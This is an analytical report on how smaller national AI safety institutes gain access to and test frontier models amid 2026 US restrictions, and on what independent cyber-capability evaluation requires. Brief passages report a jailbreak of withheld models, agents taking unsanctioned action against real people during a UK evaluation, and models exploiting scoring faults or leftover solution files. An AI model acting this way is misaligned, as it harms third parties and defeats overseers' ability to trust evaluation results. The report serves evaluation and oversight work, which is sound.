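A government can gain access to a frontier model without involving its AI safety institute. On 2 June 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed that the federal government had access to Claude Mythos through its cyber security centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it was so capable at hacking. Canada received it through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to look for security flaws in their own systems. Also on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project.

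Using a model to find vulnerabilities is different from evaluating the model. The cyber centre's task is to find flaws in government software so that somebody can fix them. An evaluator needs to know how often the model succeeds, how much human help it needs and what else it can do. To learn this, the evaluator usually has to run the model many times on systems with known flaws, because otherwise nobody can tell what the model missed.

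The centre's staff will still learn something about Mythos by using it. If it found forty serious flaws in software that experts had already checked, ministers would have good evidence of its strength, better than a system card could give them. If it found none, the software might be secure or the staff might be using the model badly. The Canadian institute could help them work out which, but Solomon mentioned only the cyber centre, so it is unclear whether the institute has access to the model or to the centre's results.

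In May 2026, South Korea's science ministry was considering joining Project Glasswing with its AI safety institute at the centre of the effort, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). At a meeting that month, the ministry asked Anthropic for information that would help the country fix vulnerabilities in advance. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, attended with a director from the country's internet security agency. Joining on these terms would give evaluators experience with a restricted model, even if the official purpose was defence.

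The Japanese government's most recent requests have also been for defensive uses. AzerNEWS's *Japan may seek expanded access to US AI models* relayed a Nikkei report of 30 October that the government wanted greater access to American models to detect vulnerabilities in its own systems. It also wanted electricity and telecommunications companies to adopt the technology. In November, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that Japan would ask American AI companies for early access to data on software flaws. A ministry could use such data to repair its software without running the model, which would be valuable for security but would not help the Japanese institute judge what the model can do.

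Ministers have good reason to put defenders first, since a hospital with a known security flaw needs a repair more urgently than an evaluation of the model that found it. Developers may also prefer requests from defenders, because an organisation that uses a model to fix its software is a satisfied user, while an evaluator may publish embarrassing findings. As a result, a minister can truthfully announce that the country has access to a frontier model while its safety institute still depends on the developer's system card.

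### The American restrictions of 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the federal government to spend up to 30 days vetting the most advanced AI systems for national security risks. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) called that month's vetting unprecedented. The vetting began to affect foreign users almost immediately.

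On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic confirmed on its website that it had received an export control directive, which barred foreign nationals from using the models. The company said it could not reliably comply and shut off access for everyone, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June.

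The government acted after finding a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. The restriction even covered foreign employees of American AI companies. The European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, which had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology. A foreign institute that relied on Anthropic's models could therefore lose access because of a dispute it had no part in.

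Singapore signed its memorandum with Microsoft on the day these controls began. South Korea announced its agreement with Anthropic five days later, while the company's two newest models were unavailable. That agreement provided for cooperation on evaluating Anthropic's models but could not make those two available again.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the United States and to a "small group of trusted partners" that the administration had approved. This account comes from OpenAI, which said it was acting at the government's request. The company added that such a process should not become the long-term default and that it expected broader availability within weeks.

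Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and only approved American organisations could use it. The British institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release but did not get this one. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear at release that no organisation outside the United States had access. This is the best-documented case of a foreign institute losing access in 2026, since the account comes from the institute's own director.

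It is less clear who made the decision. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had kept the model back at the administration's request, but the Financial Times report had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's summary. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. If the company made the decision, a foreign institute might persuade it with better security or a more useful testing programme, but the institute would need its foreign ministry's help if Washington did.

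Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Both companies had launched new models on 22 September. ITPro asked them to confirm the report but had received no response by the time it published. Since the models were already out, British testers could presumably still use them as ordinary customers, but with all the safeguards on.

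A senior US official, also unnamed, gave Politico the government's reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a fuller explanation from Reuters, that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The argument makes sense for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because American defenders could repair their software before anyone else had the model. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and would have to wait for the knowledge to protect it.

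The official's claim about "every" new frontier model also needs some qualification. De Zoete wrote that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, also in September. The policy may have allowed the British to test some models before release, perhaps once the Americans had finished, or the administration may have applied it unevenly or adopted it after Astra.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, a newsletter summary of the British coverage, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher also writes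 that the White House's order in September caused Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had restricted the model since its launch on 1 September, more than three weeks before the first reports of the request, so the order could be the cause only if the White House had acted earlier than those reports suggest.

Narayan confirmed part of the story the next day. He said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", and working with the US government and major developers. Argon is a Google model, and the September reports were about OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't show that the institute had regained everything those two companies might have withheld. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that the testing would continue, but he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology had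 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American side of the arrangement is still unsettled. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, a Spanish version of a November AP report, describes a recent request that US CAISI's officials report informally to a White House office. AP attributed this to two anonymous former government officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. If foreign access has to wait for an American review, the timing could depend increasingly on White House staff rather than on the evaluators.

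### Institutes with weaker claims than Britain's

In this dispute, the British institute had the advantages of years of experience, existing agreements with developers, and a minister who was reportedly able to change the administration's mind. Even so, almost six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement, and he did not say that the institute had received that model. An institute with 30 staff and a memorandum about exchanging views would have had less to offer Washington and no specific promise to cite.

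The September request can have changed little for the South Korean institute, which had no pre-release access to lose. The June restrictions were more serious for institutes without such access because they affected ordinary customers. For 18 days, these institutes could not test Mythos 5 or Fable 5 even through a public interface. Staged releases cause a milder version of the same problem. While a developer offers a model only to approved American partners, an institute abroad can read the system card but cannot check its claims.

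A rule that American evaluators go first would also use up much of the time available before a launch. At a White House meeting in August, officials and companies discussed giving government evaluators up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models, Money Today reported. If the Americans took 20 of those days, the British institute could have the remaining ten. A third institute might get a few days alongside the British if the developer had engineers to spare, and otherwise would start on launch day. Giving several institutes access at once would avoid the queue, but each extra copy or account increases the risk of a leak, which is a concern for both developers and the US government.

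Smaller governments could try to get access by law. South Korea, for instance, could require developers to submit a model before selling it in the country. This would probably work for domestic companies, but an American developer might launch late there or not at all. US export controls could also forbid it to hand over the model even if it was willing. Losing sales in a small market is also a weaker threat than losing them in the whole European Union.

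Developers can give evaluators more access when they choose to. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can receive source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo's access includes some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than the published terms of any agreement with a smaller institute provide. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators itself, and it linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord that it and five other companies had joined in September.

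The accord has so far produced plans for oversight inside the United States. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that administration officials set when they met the companies on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these steps gives a foreign institute access to a model. The auditors' reports could be useful abroad if the companies publish them, but an institute would be reading another disclosure rather than testing the model itself.

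France and Canada have had a slightly better claim to test models since November, when both backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, also joined and committed to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed.

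The pledge may well lead to some testing of Mistral's and Cohere's models, because their own governments signed it with them. But if the White House again asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back a model, they would have to choose between a declaration they had signed in Paris and a request from a government that can impose export controls on them. The events of June and September suggest that they would comply with the request, at least for the first few weeks after a launch, when an independent test would be most useful to a foreign government.

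Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties, and the pre-release plan under discussion at the White House in August would have excluded them.

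## What have the smaller institutes tested and found by themselves?

The South Korean institute had tested 42 AI models by August 2026 and published an evaluation of one, Kanana, from the South Korean company Kakao, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. The other smaller institutes have mostly published guidance, testing tools and research. Much of this would help a company check its own chatbot, but it is less useful to a government checking a developer's claim about a frontier model.

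| Kind of output | Main examples | Level of use it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Japan's guides to evaluation and red-teaming; Canada's advice on reporting results | Reading and questioning |
| Tools and datasets | Japan's evaluation software; Singapore's Moonshot | Rerunning or independent testing, if the institute uses them on a model |
| Research grants and projects | Canada's academic grants and 13 government-directed projects | None directly |
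| Tests of named models | South Korea's evaluation of Kanana | Independent testing |

No institute in these examples repeated a developer's own test and published the two scores side by side, which would be the most direct way to check a system card.

### South Korea's 42 models

Some of the 42 models were foreign, and the tests covered the models' ability to attack computer systems. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), a newspaper's account of a visit to the institute, says the tests also covered national security risks and the behaviour of AI agents acting on their own.

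These subjects fit the institute's stated priorities, which cover much the same dangers as those of its British and American counterparts. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that need managing at national level, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission.

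South Korea's institute keeps its results mostly secret. In January 2025 its director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it would not disclose its evaluation results and noted that institutions use different evaluation criteria, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. Two institutes with different criteria could indeed give the same model very different scores. A detailed account of how well a model attacks networks could also help attackers. South Korean ministers can presumably read the unpublished results, so the tests may still be useful to the government. But outsiders cannot judge how good the tests were, and institutes in other countries cannot use the results to avoid repeating them.

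Kim described some of the institute's other work in a November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). The institute had evaluated the safety of models in a government programme to develop South Korean foundation models, helped assess AI at Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed it, and worked with a Singaporean research body on ways to test agents.

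| Subject | Access | Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 (December 2025) | After release | Safety benchmarks | — | Kanana scored higher than both |
| 42 domestic and foreign models (by August 2026) | After release | Several kinds, including offensive cyber | — | Unpublished, apart from Kanana |
| Models in the government's foundation-model programme | — | Safety evaluation | — | — |
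| AI at Kakao and the National Assembly | Before use | — | — | — |
| AI agents, with a Singaporean research body | — | Agent safety | — | — |

Kim's account of checks before use seems to conflict with the science ministry's statement in August that the institute had never tested a model before release, but both could be true. If the National Assembly bought a chatbot built on a model that had been public for six months, the institute could test the chatbot before it was used without having had early access to the model. The Kakao case is harder to explain this way because Kakao develops its own models, but that work may have involved a new service using an older model, or may have happened after August. Kim still listed access to models before release as a problem to solve.

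Access should be easier in the foundation-model programme, since the government runs it. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reported that the ministry released scores from the programme's second stage in August 2026, after a controversy over "blind evaluation". The ministry released them under pressure, which suggests that publication is not yet routine even for models that the state supports. In the interview, Kim did not say what the institute's safety tests of these models had found.

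### The Kanana evaluation

The ministry announced the results of its safety evaluation of Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 on 29 December 2025. The model is multimodal, meaning it handles more than one kind of material, such as text and images. The ministry carried out the evaluation with the institute and TTA, a telecommunications standards body, using South Korea's own evaluation tools. Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Edaily describes the two foreign models as similar in scale to Kakao's.

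This was an easy case of independent testing. Both comparison models are open-weight, so the evaluators could test them without the developers' cooperation. By December 2025, Llama 3.1 was 17 months old and Mistral 0.3 was 19, and neither was close to the frontier. MLex reports the ranking without scores or a sample size, so Kanana's lead could have been large or trivial.

The choice of what to publish is a bigger concern. From evaluations covering 42 models, the ministry singled out the one in which a domestic product beat two foreign ones. The ministry promotes South Korean AI, and Kim said when the institute opened that it would help the country's companies sell abroad. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted the scores, but a foreign customer might reasonably wonder whether the ministry would have published the results if Kanana had lost. The ministry could address this by announcing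 before the tests begin which models' results it will publish.

AssurAI is a Korean-language safety benchmark that TTA, the university KAIST and Kakao built together in November 2025. It has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories, and another AI model grades the answers. In 2026 Kakao published AssurAI results for two small models in its Kanana-2 series, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, as 정 reported in *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다*. The smaller model scored 0.70, against 0.68 for Google's Gemma and 0.58 for Alibaba's Qwen. The larger one also scored 0.70, against 0.66 for Gemma and 0.62 for Qwen.

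If each item is scored pass or fail, a gap of 0.02 on 9,560 items is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could easily be due to the grading. A grader that wrongly passed two more answers in every hundred from Kanana than from Gemma would produce the whole gap. Kakao says that using a model as the grader reduces subjective variation. It probably does make the grading more consistent, but a consistent grader can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Kakao also helped write the test on which its own models came first. If the ministry's December evaluation relied on AssurAI, it would share that weakness.

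### What depth does the pace allow?

The South Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 and had tested 42 models by early August 2026, or about two a month. The recent pace may have been much faster, because MLex calls the Kanana evaluation the country's first. If that is literally true, the institute tested the other 41 models in a little over seven months, or nearly six a month. But "first" may only mean the first that the ministry announced, since the institute had already taken part in joint tests with other countries. The recent pace was probably between two and six models a month.

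About 30 researchers from the Korea AI Safety Institute attended a workshop on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in January 2026, according to its *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026), so the institute seems to have reached its planned size. If ten of them only tested models, each model would get five person-months of work at two models a month, but less than two at six a month. They presumably also build some of the tests, which leaves less time to run them.

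That is plenty for a benchmark like AssurAI. A script sends the questions to the model, a second model grades the answers, and a staff member checks a sample of the grades. Once the software works, one engineer could test a new model in a few days, and most of the remaining work would be writing up the results.

Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack takes much longer. Money Today describes a British test in which an OpenAI model had to get through 32 stages on a simulated corporate network, a task that would have taken experts about 20 hours. The model succeeded in two of ten attempts. Someone has to build that network and read the record of each failed attempt to see whether the model lacked the skill or a broken tool stopped it. With two successes in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 56 percent. Narrowing that range to about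 ten percentage points either side would take roughly 60 attempts, and doing this for all 42 models would take more than 2,500.

Kim sees the same problem. He said that evaluators can no longer rely on fixed questions, because these do not show what an agent will do. They have to watch it complete a whole task with several tools in a virtual environment. In a cyber test, that means following the model from finding a flaw to getting into the system and reaching its target. Longer tasks and repeated runs need more computing power and money. He has asked the government for a testing facility, cut off from outside networks, that South Korean companies could also use. He also wants private firms to take over some specialist work, because testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals requires different skills from testing whether a product is addictive for teenagers.

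The institute therefore probably runs automated benchmarks on most of the 42 models and tests only a few in depth. This is a sensible use of a small staff, provided ministers know which kind of test each model had. A benchmark can show that a model has a problem without a long investigation, for example if the model gives harmful answers to 500 of 9,560 questions. A short test that finds no hacking ability is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has.

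A broad survey also lets the institute compare models from different companies on the same questions, which is rarely possible using the system cards each company publishes. A ministry choosing between four models for a public service would find that comparison more useful than a deep study of one of them.

### Testing software

Japan's AI Safety Institute released a testing tool that anyone can use, the AI safety evaluation environment (aisev), in September 2025, along with its source code and a dataset. According to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it built the tool because many companies lacked the expertise to turn the general advice in its earlier evaluation guides into specific test questions. The tool comes with questions that follow the guides, and companies can adapt both the questions and the code.

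The Japanese institute designed aisev for businesses that build or supply AI systems. An insurer could use it to check whether its customer chatbot reveals personal data. The institute's definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, along with physical, psychological and economic harm. These concerns are broader than the capabilities that dominate a frontier model's system card. An official who wanted to know whether a new model could break into a power company's network would need a different test.

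Companies also have a say in how the tool develops, and about ten of them joined a task force on it in October 2025. The task force's report, Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026), lists SB Intuitions and NTT among the members. It warns about both unsafe AI and AI that is safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it. The second worry is a reasonable one for companies to raise, since a chatbot that refuses every question about medicine is safe but useless. However, some of the firms whose products the tool might test are helping to decide how a test should balance safety and usefulness.

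The institute's staff could still use the tool to check a developer's claims by running it on a commercial model through the public interface and publishing the scores. This testing would be independent but fairly shallow. The Japanese report's account of the year's work includes no such test of a named commercial model by the institute alone. The report lists "Develop in-house capabilities for AI evaluation" among the future directions, which suggests that in March 2026 the institute did not consider its own testing capacity adequate. At that point, only one of its six teams had "technical verification" among its listed tasks, alongside surveys, guides and international coordination. By July the institute had a team for evaluation and research, so testing seems to have become a higher priority.

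Singapore's best-known tool is Moonshot, which institutes in other countries have used. Slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute list it with Britain's Inspect as the evaluation tools for the Network's joint tests. Its use abroad gives Singapore some influence over how others test, because a tool affects which measurements are easy to make and how evaluators record them. Evaluators outside Singapore are also likely to notice faults that the developers missed.

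Singapore also runs the AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which draws testers from several countries. The Japanese institute took part again in January 2026, bringing private security companies, to learn techniques and exchange ideas with other participants. Such a challenge gives a small institute far more testers than it could employ, but coverage is uneven because participants tend to go after whatever interests them or looks easy to break. Twenty successful attacks on one weakness and none on another may only show where people spent their time.

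### Guidance

The Japanese institute has mostly produced guidance, and it published new versions of two guides in March 2025. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2025) sets out what an evaluator should look at, and the revision added examples for multimodal systems. The other guide covers red-teaming. The institute had a prototype AI system red-teamed, then added the detailed procedures and a report on the exercise to the guide. This makes the guide better evidence of skill than one compiled from other people's papers, although a prototype is a much easier target than a frontier model with a large company's safeguards.

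The institute has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, drawn from academic papers and other publications. The catalogue became reference material for a government subcommittee on AI security, and the institute published a longer version as an academic paper in June 2025. Officials could use it to question developers. They could compare a system card with the catalogue, mark the attacks that the developer tested against, and ask about the others. This would take one knowledgeable person perhaps a day. In January 2026 the institute added a handbook on responding to AI incidents, which could similarly help officials when a company reports an incident.

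The institute's other publications have less to do with frontier models and include guidebooks on data quality and on the role of a chief AI officer. The institute also helps maintain the government's AI guidelines for business, and its staff draft international standards. Japanese companies may well need this work more urgently than another evaluation of an American model. But the secretariat is too small to do this much writing and also build a large testing programme.

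The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published its first blog post, on what information evaluators should share about their results, on 8 July 2026. The subject suits an institute with few evaluators of its own, because anyone who knows what a good evaluation report should contain can look for the same things in a system card, such as how many times the developer ran a test and under what conditions. Results can be very hard to interpret without such details, as with the Kanana announcement, which gave a ranking but no scores or sample size.

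In March 2026, the South Korean institute released an official Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research by experts from about 30 countries. Its specialists worked on the terminology, and the edition includes examples of South Korean law and technology from members of its consortium, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). This work belongs to the first level, reading. It helps officials who would struggle with a long technical report in English, but the 2026 edition of the original was already available when the translation came out.

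### Canada's projects and grants

Canada's 13 government-directed projects include work on benchmarks and evaluations for AI models, and on deepfakes, robots and agents. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes the projects by theme and does not report results. Domestic and international partners are involved, so it is hard to tell how much of the work government researchers do themselves.

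The benchmark projects are the most directly relevant to developer disclosures. If the National Research Council builds a test that no developer has seen, it can test a new model without worrying that the company trained the model on the answers. A detector from the deepfake projects helps a bank or a court recognise a forged recording, whichever model made it, but it doesn't show whether a developer has described its model accurately.

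The academic grants are even further removed from the institute's own work, and are evidence of Canada's research strength rather than of the institute's ability to read, question or test. A professor could win one and write an excellent paper on misinformation without ever looking at a system card. The grants do train people whom the institute could later hire or consult, and some of the methods may be useful for testing.

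Canada also co-leads the Network's research on the risks of AI-generated content with Australia. The two countries published a research agenda on the subject in July 2025. It counts as guidance because it sets out questions for researchers to work on.

### Has only South Korea published an evaluation?

In August 2026, Money Today asked South Korea's science ministry about the lack of testing before release. The ministry replied that its institute led in publishing results, and that public bodies had very rarely evaluated commercial models and published the findings. By the ministry's count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never done so.

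The count for Britain looks wrong because the ministry seems to have left out the British institute's published report on an OpenAI model and the simulated corporate network, which the same article describes. The ministry may have meant something narrower by "evaluated", such as a general safety assessment, but then it should have said so.

Whether the claim about the others is right depends on whether joint work counts. Canada and its partners published model testing results in February 2025, and Japan's annual report lists published evaluation reports from later joint exercises, including some on the Singaporean institute's website. The first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3. MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* reports that the British, Japanese, Singaporean and South Korean institutes jointly assessed models from Google and Mistral AI. Meta, Google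 and Mistral AI are all commercial developers. The ministry counted joint projects for Britain, so it should have counted them for Japan, Singapore and Canada too.

The claim holds up better if it covers only evaluations that one country ran alone. In that case, the ministry seems to be right about Japan, whose institute lists no such test in its annual report, where it would have had good reason to include one. Canada's descriptions of its work mention joint testing but no published evaluation of a commercial model by the Canadian institute alone. The claim remains unconfirmed for Singapore, France, Australia and the EU.

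This is probably true of Australia and not much of a criticism, since the government was still setting up the institute in May 2026. France is harder to judge, because an evaluation could appear under the name of LNE or Inria without mentioning the institute. India does not appear in the ministry's comparison. It hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, where the Network released a document on where its members agree and disagree about evaluation, but hosting a summit is not evidence that the Indian institute has tested a model.

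South Korea therefore has a small lead, which rests on one published evaluation of a domestic model. The institute carried out that evaluation with a ministry and a standards body.

### Testing in local languages

Smaller institutes may know things about local use that developers don't. Kim said in an interview that the same AI can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a score from abroad is not enough to judge how safe a model is in South Korea. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean because its developer trained it on fewer Korean examples. It might also fail to recognise a Korean slur or a scam typical of South Korea.

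The AssurAI results may contain a finding of this kind. Qwen scored 0.12 below the smaller Kanana-2 model on the Korean questions, which would matter to a South Korean company considering Qwen. But Qwen might be just as far behind in English. To find out, an evaluator would have to give both models the same questions in both languages and compare the gaps. AssurAI was also partly Kakao's work, so even a clear result would not be a discovery by the institute.

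Canada has a different kind of local knowledge because many of its residents speak languages from other parts of the world. It contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the multilingual evaluations that Singapore and Britain lead. One of its two longer academic projects studies bias against dialects, which evaluators could easily miss if they tested only the standard form of a language. Both contributions are useful, but neither has yet produced a published example of a flaw that a developer had overlooked.

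On 12 November 2026 South Korea's ministry and institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous behaviour they come across when using AI. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and evaluations, and passes them on to the companies concerned. It also plans to open a website early in 2027 where the public can report problems. The volunteers may find failures that nobody at an American company would think to test for, such as bad advice about a South Korean benefit or exam, and the institute could then ask the developer about a specific, confirmed example. However, 80 people will not produce a reliable estimate of how often a model fails.

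## What does it take to check a developer's claim independently?

An evaluator has to give a model the same test many times to estimate how often it succeeds. Testing a model on a long cyberattack requires the right version of the model, a realistic network to attack, engineers who can bring out its best performance, and specialists who can judge what it did. Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview are a useful example because the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model and published many of the details.

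Anthropic's *System Card* for the model, dated 7 April 2026, reported a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores. According to *Section 3*, hugobowne's online summary of the card's cyber chapter, outside testers found that the model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert more than ten hours, and that no other frontier model had done so. A ministry in Tokyo or Ottawa might ask its own institute whether this is true.

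### The British test

UK AISI tested an OpenAI model on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack that would take a human expert 20 hours. A model has to explore a network of about 20 computers in four sections and then take it over completely. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

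The simulation is easier than most real attacks because the model starts inside the network, faces no active defenders and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Getting the right model

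The version that finished 3 times had the same name as the one that finished 6 times. An institute that tested the first and compared its result with a claim about the second could wrongly accuse the developer of exaggerating. Institutes therefore need the developer to confirm which version they have, and an engineer to record the settings. This costs little money, but how long it takes depends on the developer.

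In a joint test in July, the British and American institutes examined American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, according to UK AISI and US CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A smaller institute that uses the public version may measure the effect of the filters rather than the model's underlying capabilities.

Even an open-weight model can perform worse than it should. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that some providers run models at reduced numerical precision or with faulty software, which is hard to detect from the final score. It recommends running a few tasks first, comparing the results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This check is sensible, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting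 the set-up until the scores match is no longer checking the developer's scores independently.

### Building or borrowing a test

Building a network like The Last Ones takes engineers who can run dozens of connected machines and security specialists who know how attackers move between them. They have to plant weaknesses that form a complete path and make sure there is no accidental shortcut. Timing human experts on the network would add 100 hours of work if five of them each took 20 hours to finish. Even UK AISI has few such timings for its longest tasks and relies on expert estimates for most of its shorter ones.

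Tests can also become too easy. In early April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that had finished The Last Ones. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and so had Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI expects that undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and is working on networks with active monitoring and defences. If a small institute spent a year copying the current design, the test might no longer be useful by the time it was ready.

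A smaller institute could instead borrow a test. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The benchmark tests one skill rather than a whole attack, and developers may have trained their models on the published material. Another government's private test would avoid the second problem, if that government were willing to lend it.

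### Elicitation and running

An engineer then has to find the prompts, tools and settings that work best for the model. A long attack may also require software that summarizes the model's earlier work, because otherwise the model fills its context window and loses track of what it has tried.

The Network's guide suggests setting aside two to five tasks for first attempts, using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks to tune the set-up, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Without this separation, the engineer may find settings that suit those particular tasks and report a higher score than the model would get on new ones. An institute with a single simulated network cannot divide it this way, so it would have to tune the set-up on shorter tasks and keep those settings for the long attack.

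The budget for each attempt matters at least as much as the prompts. Evaluators usually set it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and no model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million, according to its July analysis, *More compute, more capability*. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, explained that a model that scores 5 percent on a set of cyber tasks with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, which works out to about five percentage points per doubling in that example.

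These budgets are affordable, at least for one attempt. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the attack, and UK AISI has not published the cost of a run that did.

For Mythos Preview, the best available figure is therefore an estimate. An early estimate of $12,500 per run priced every token as output, the most expensive kind. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, treats that figure as a ceiling. Because Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus, he scales the $85 Opus figure up to a few hundred dollars (exactly $425). The actual cost could differ considerably, since a stronger model may use its tokens differently.

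The institute also needs to contain the model during the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* described agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. A team that runs such tests needs an engineer who can isolate the network and someone to monitor the model.

### Grading

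A computer can record whether the model reached step 32, but someone still has to check how it got there, because models sometimes find solution files that the evaluators left behind or exploit a fault in the scoring.

A long attempt may produce a record that nobody can read in full. Evaluators can use another model to search the records for cheating or refusals, but they need to read a sample themselves to check that it finds what it should. A security specialist is particularly useful when a model stalls. UK AISI could not tell from the number of steps alone whether the open-weight models that stalled lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to a government because a human accomplice could fairly easily supply the plan.

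### Is 6 out of 10 better than 3 out of 10?

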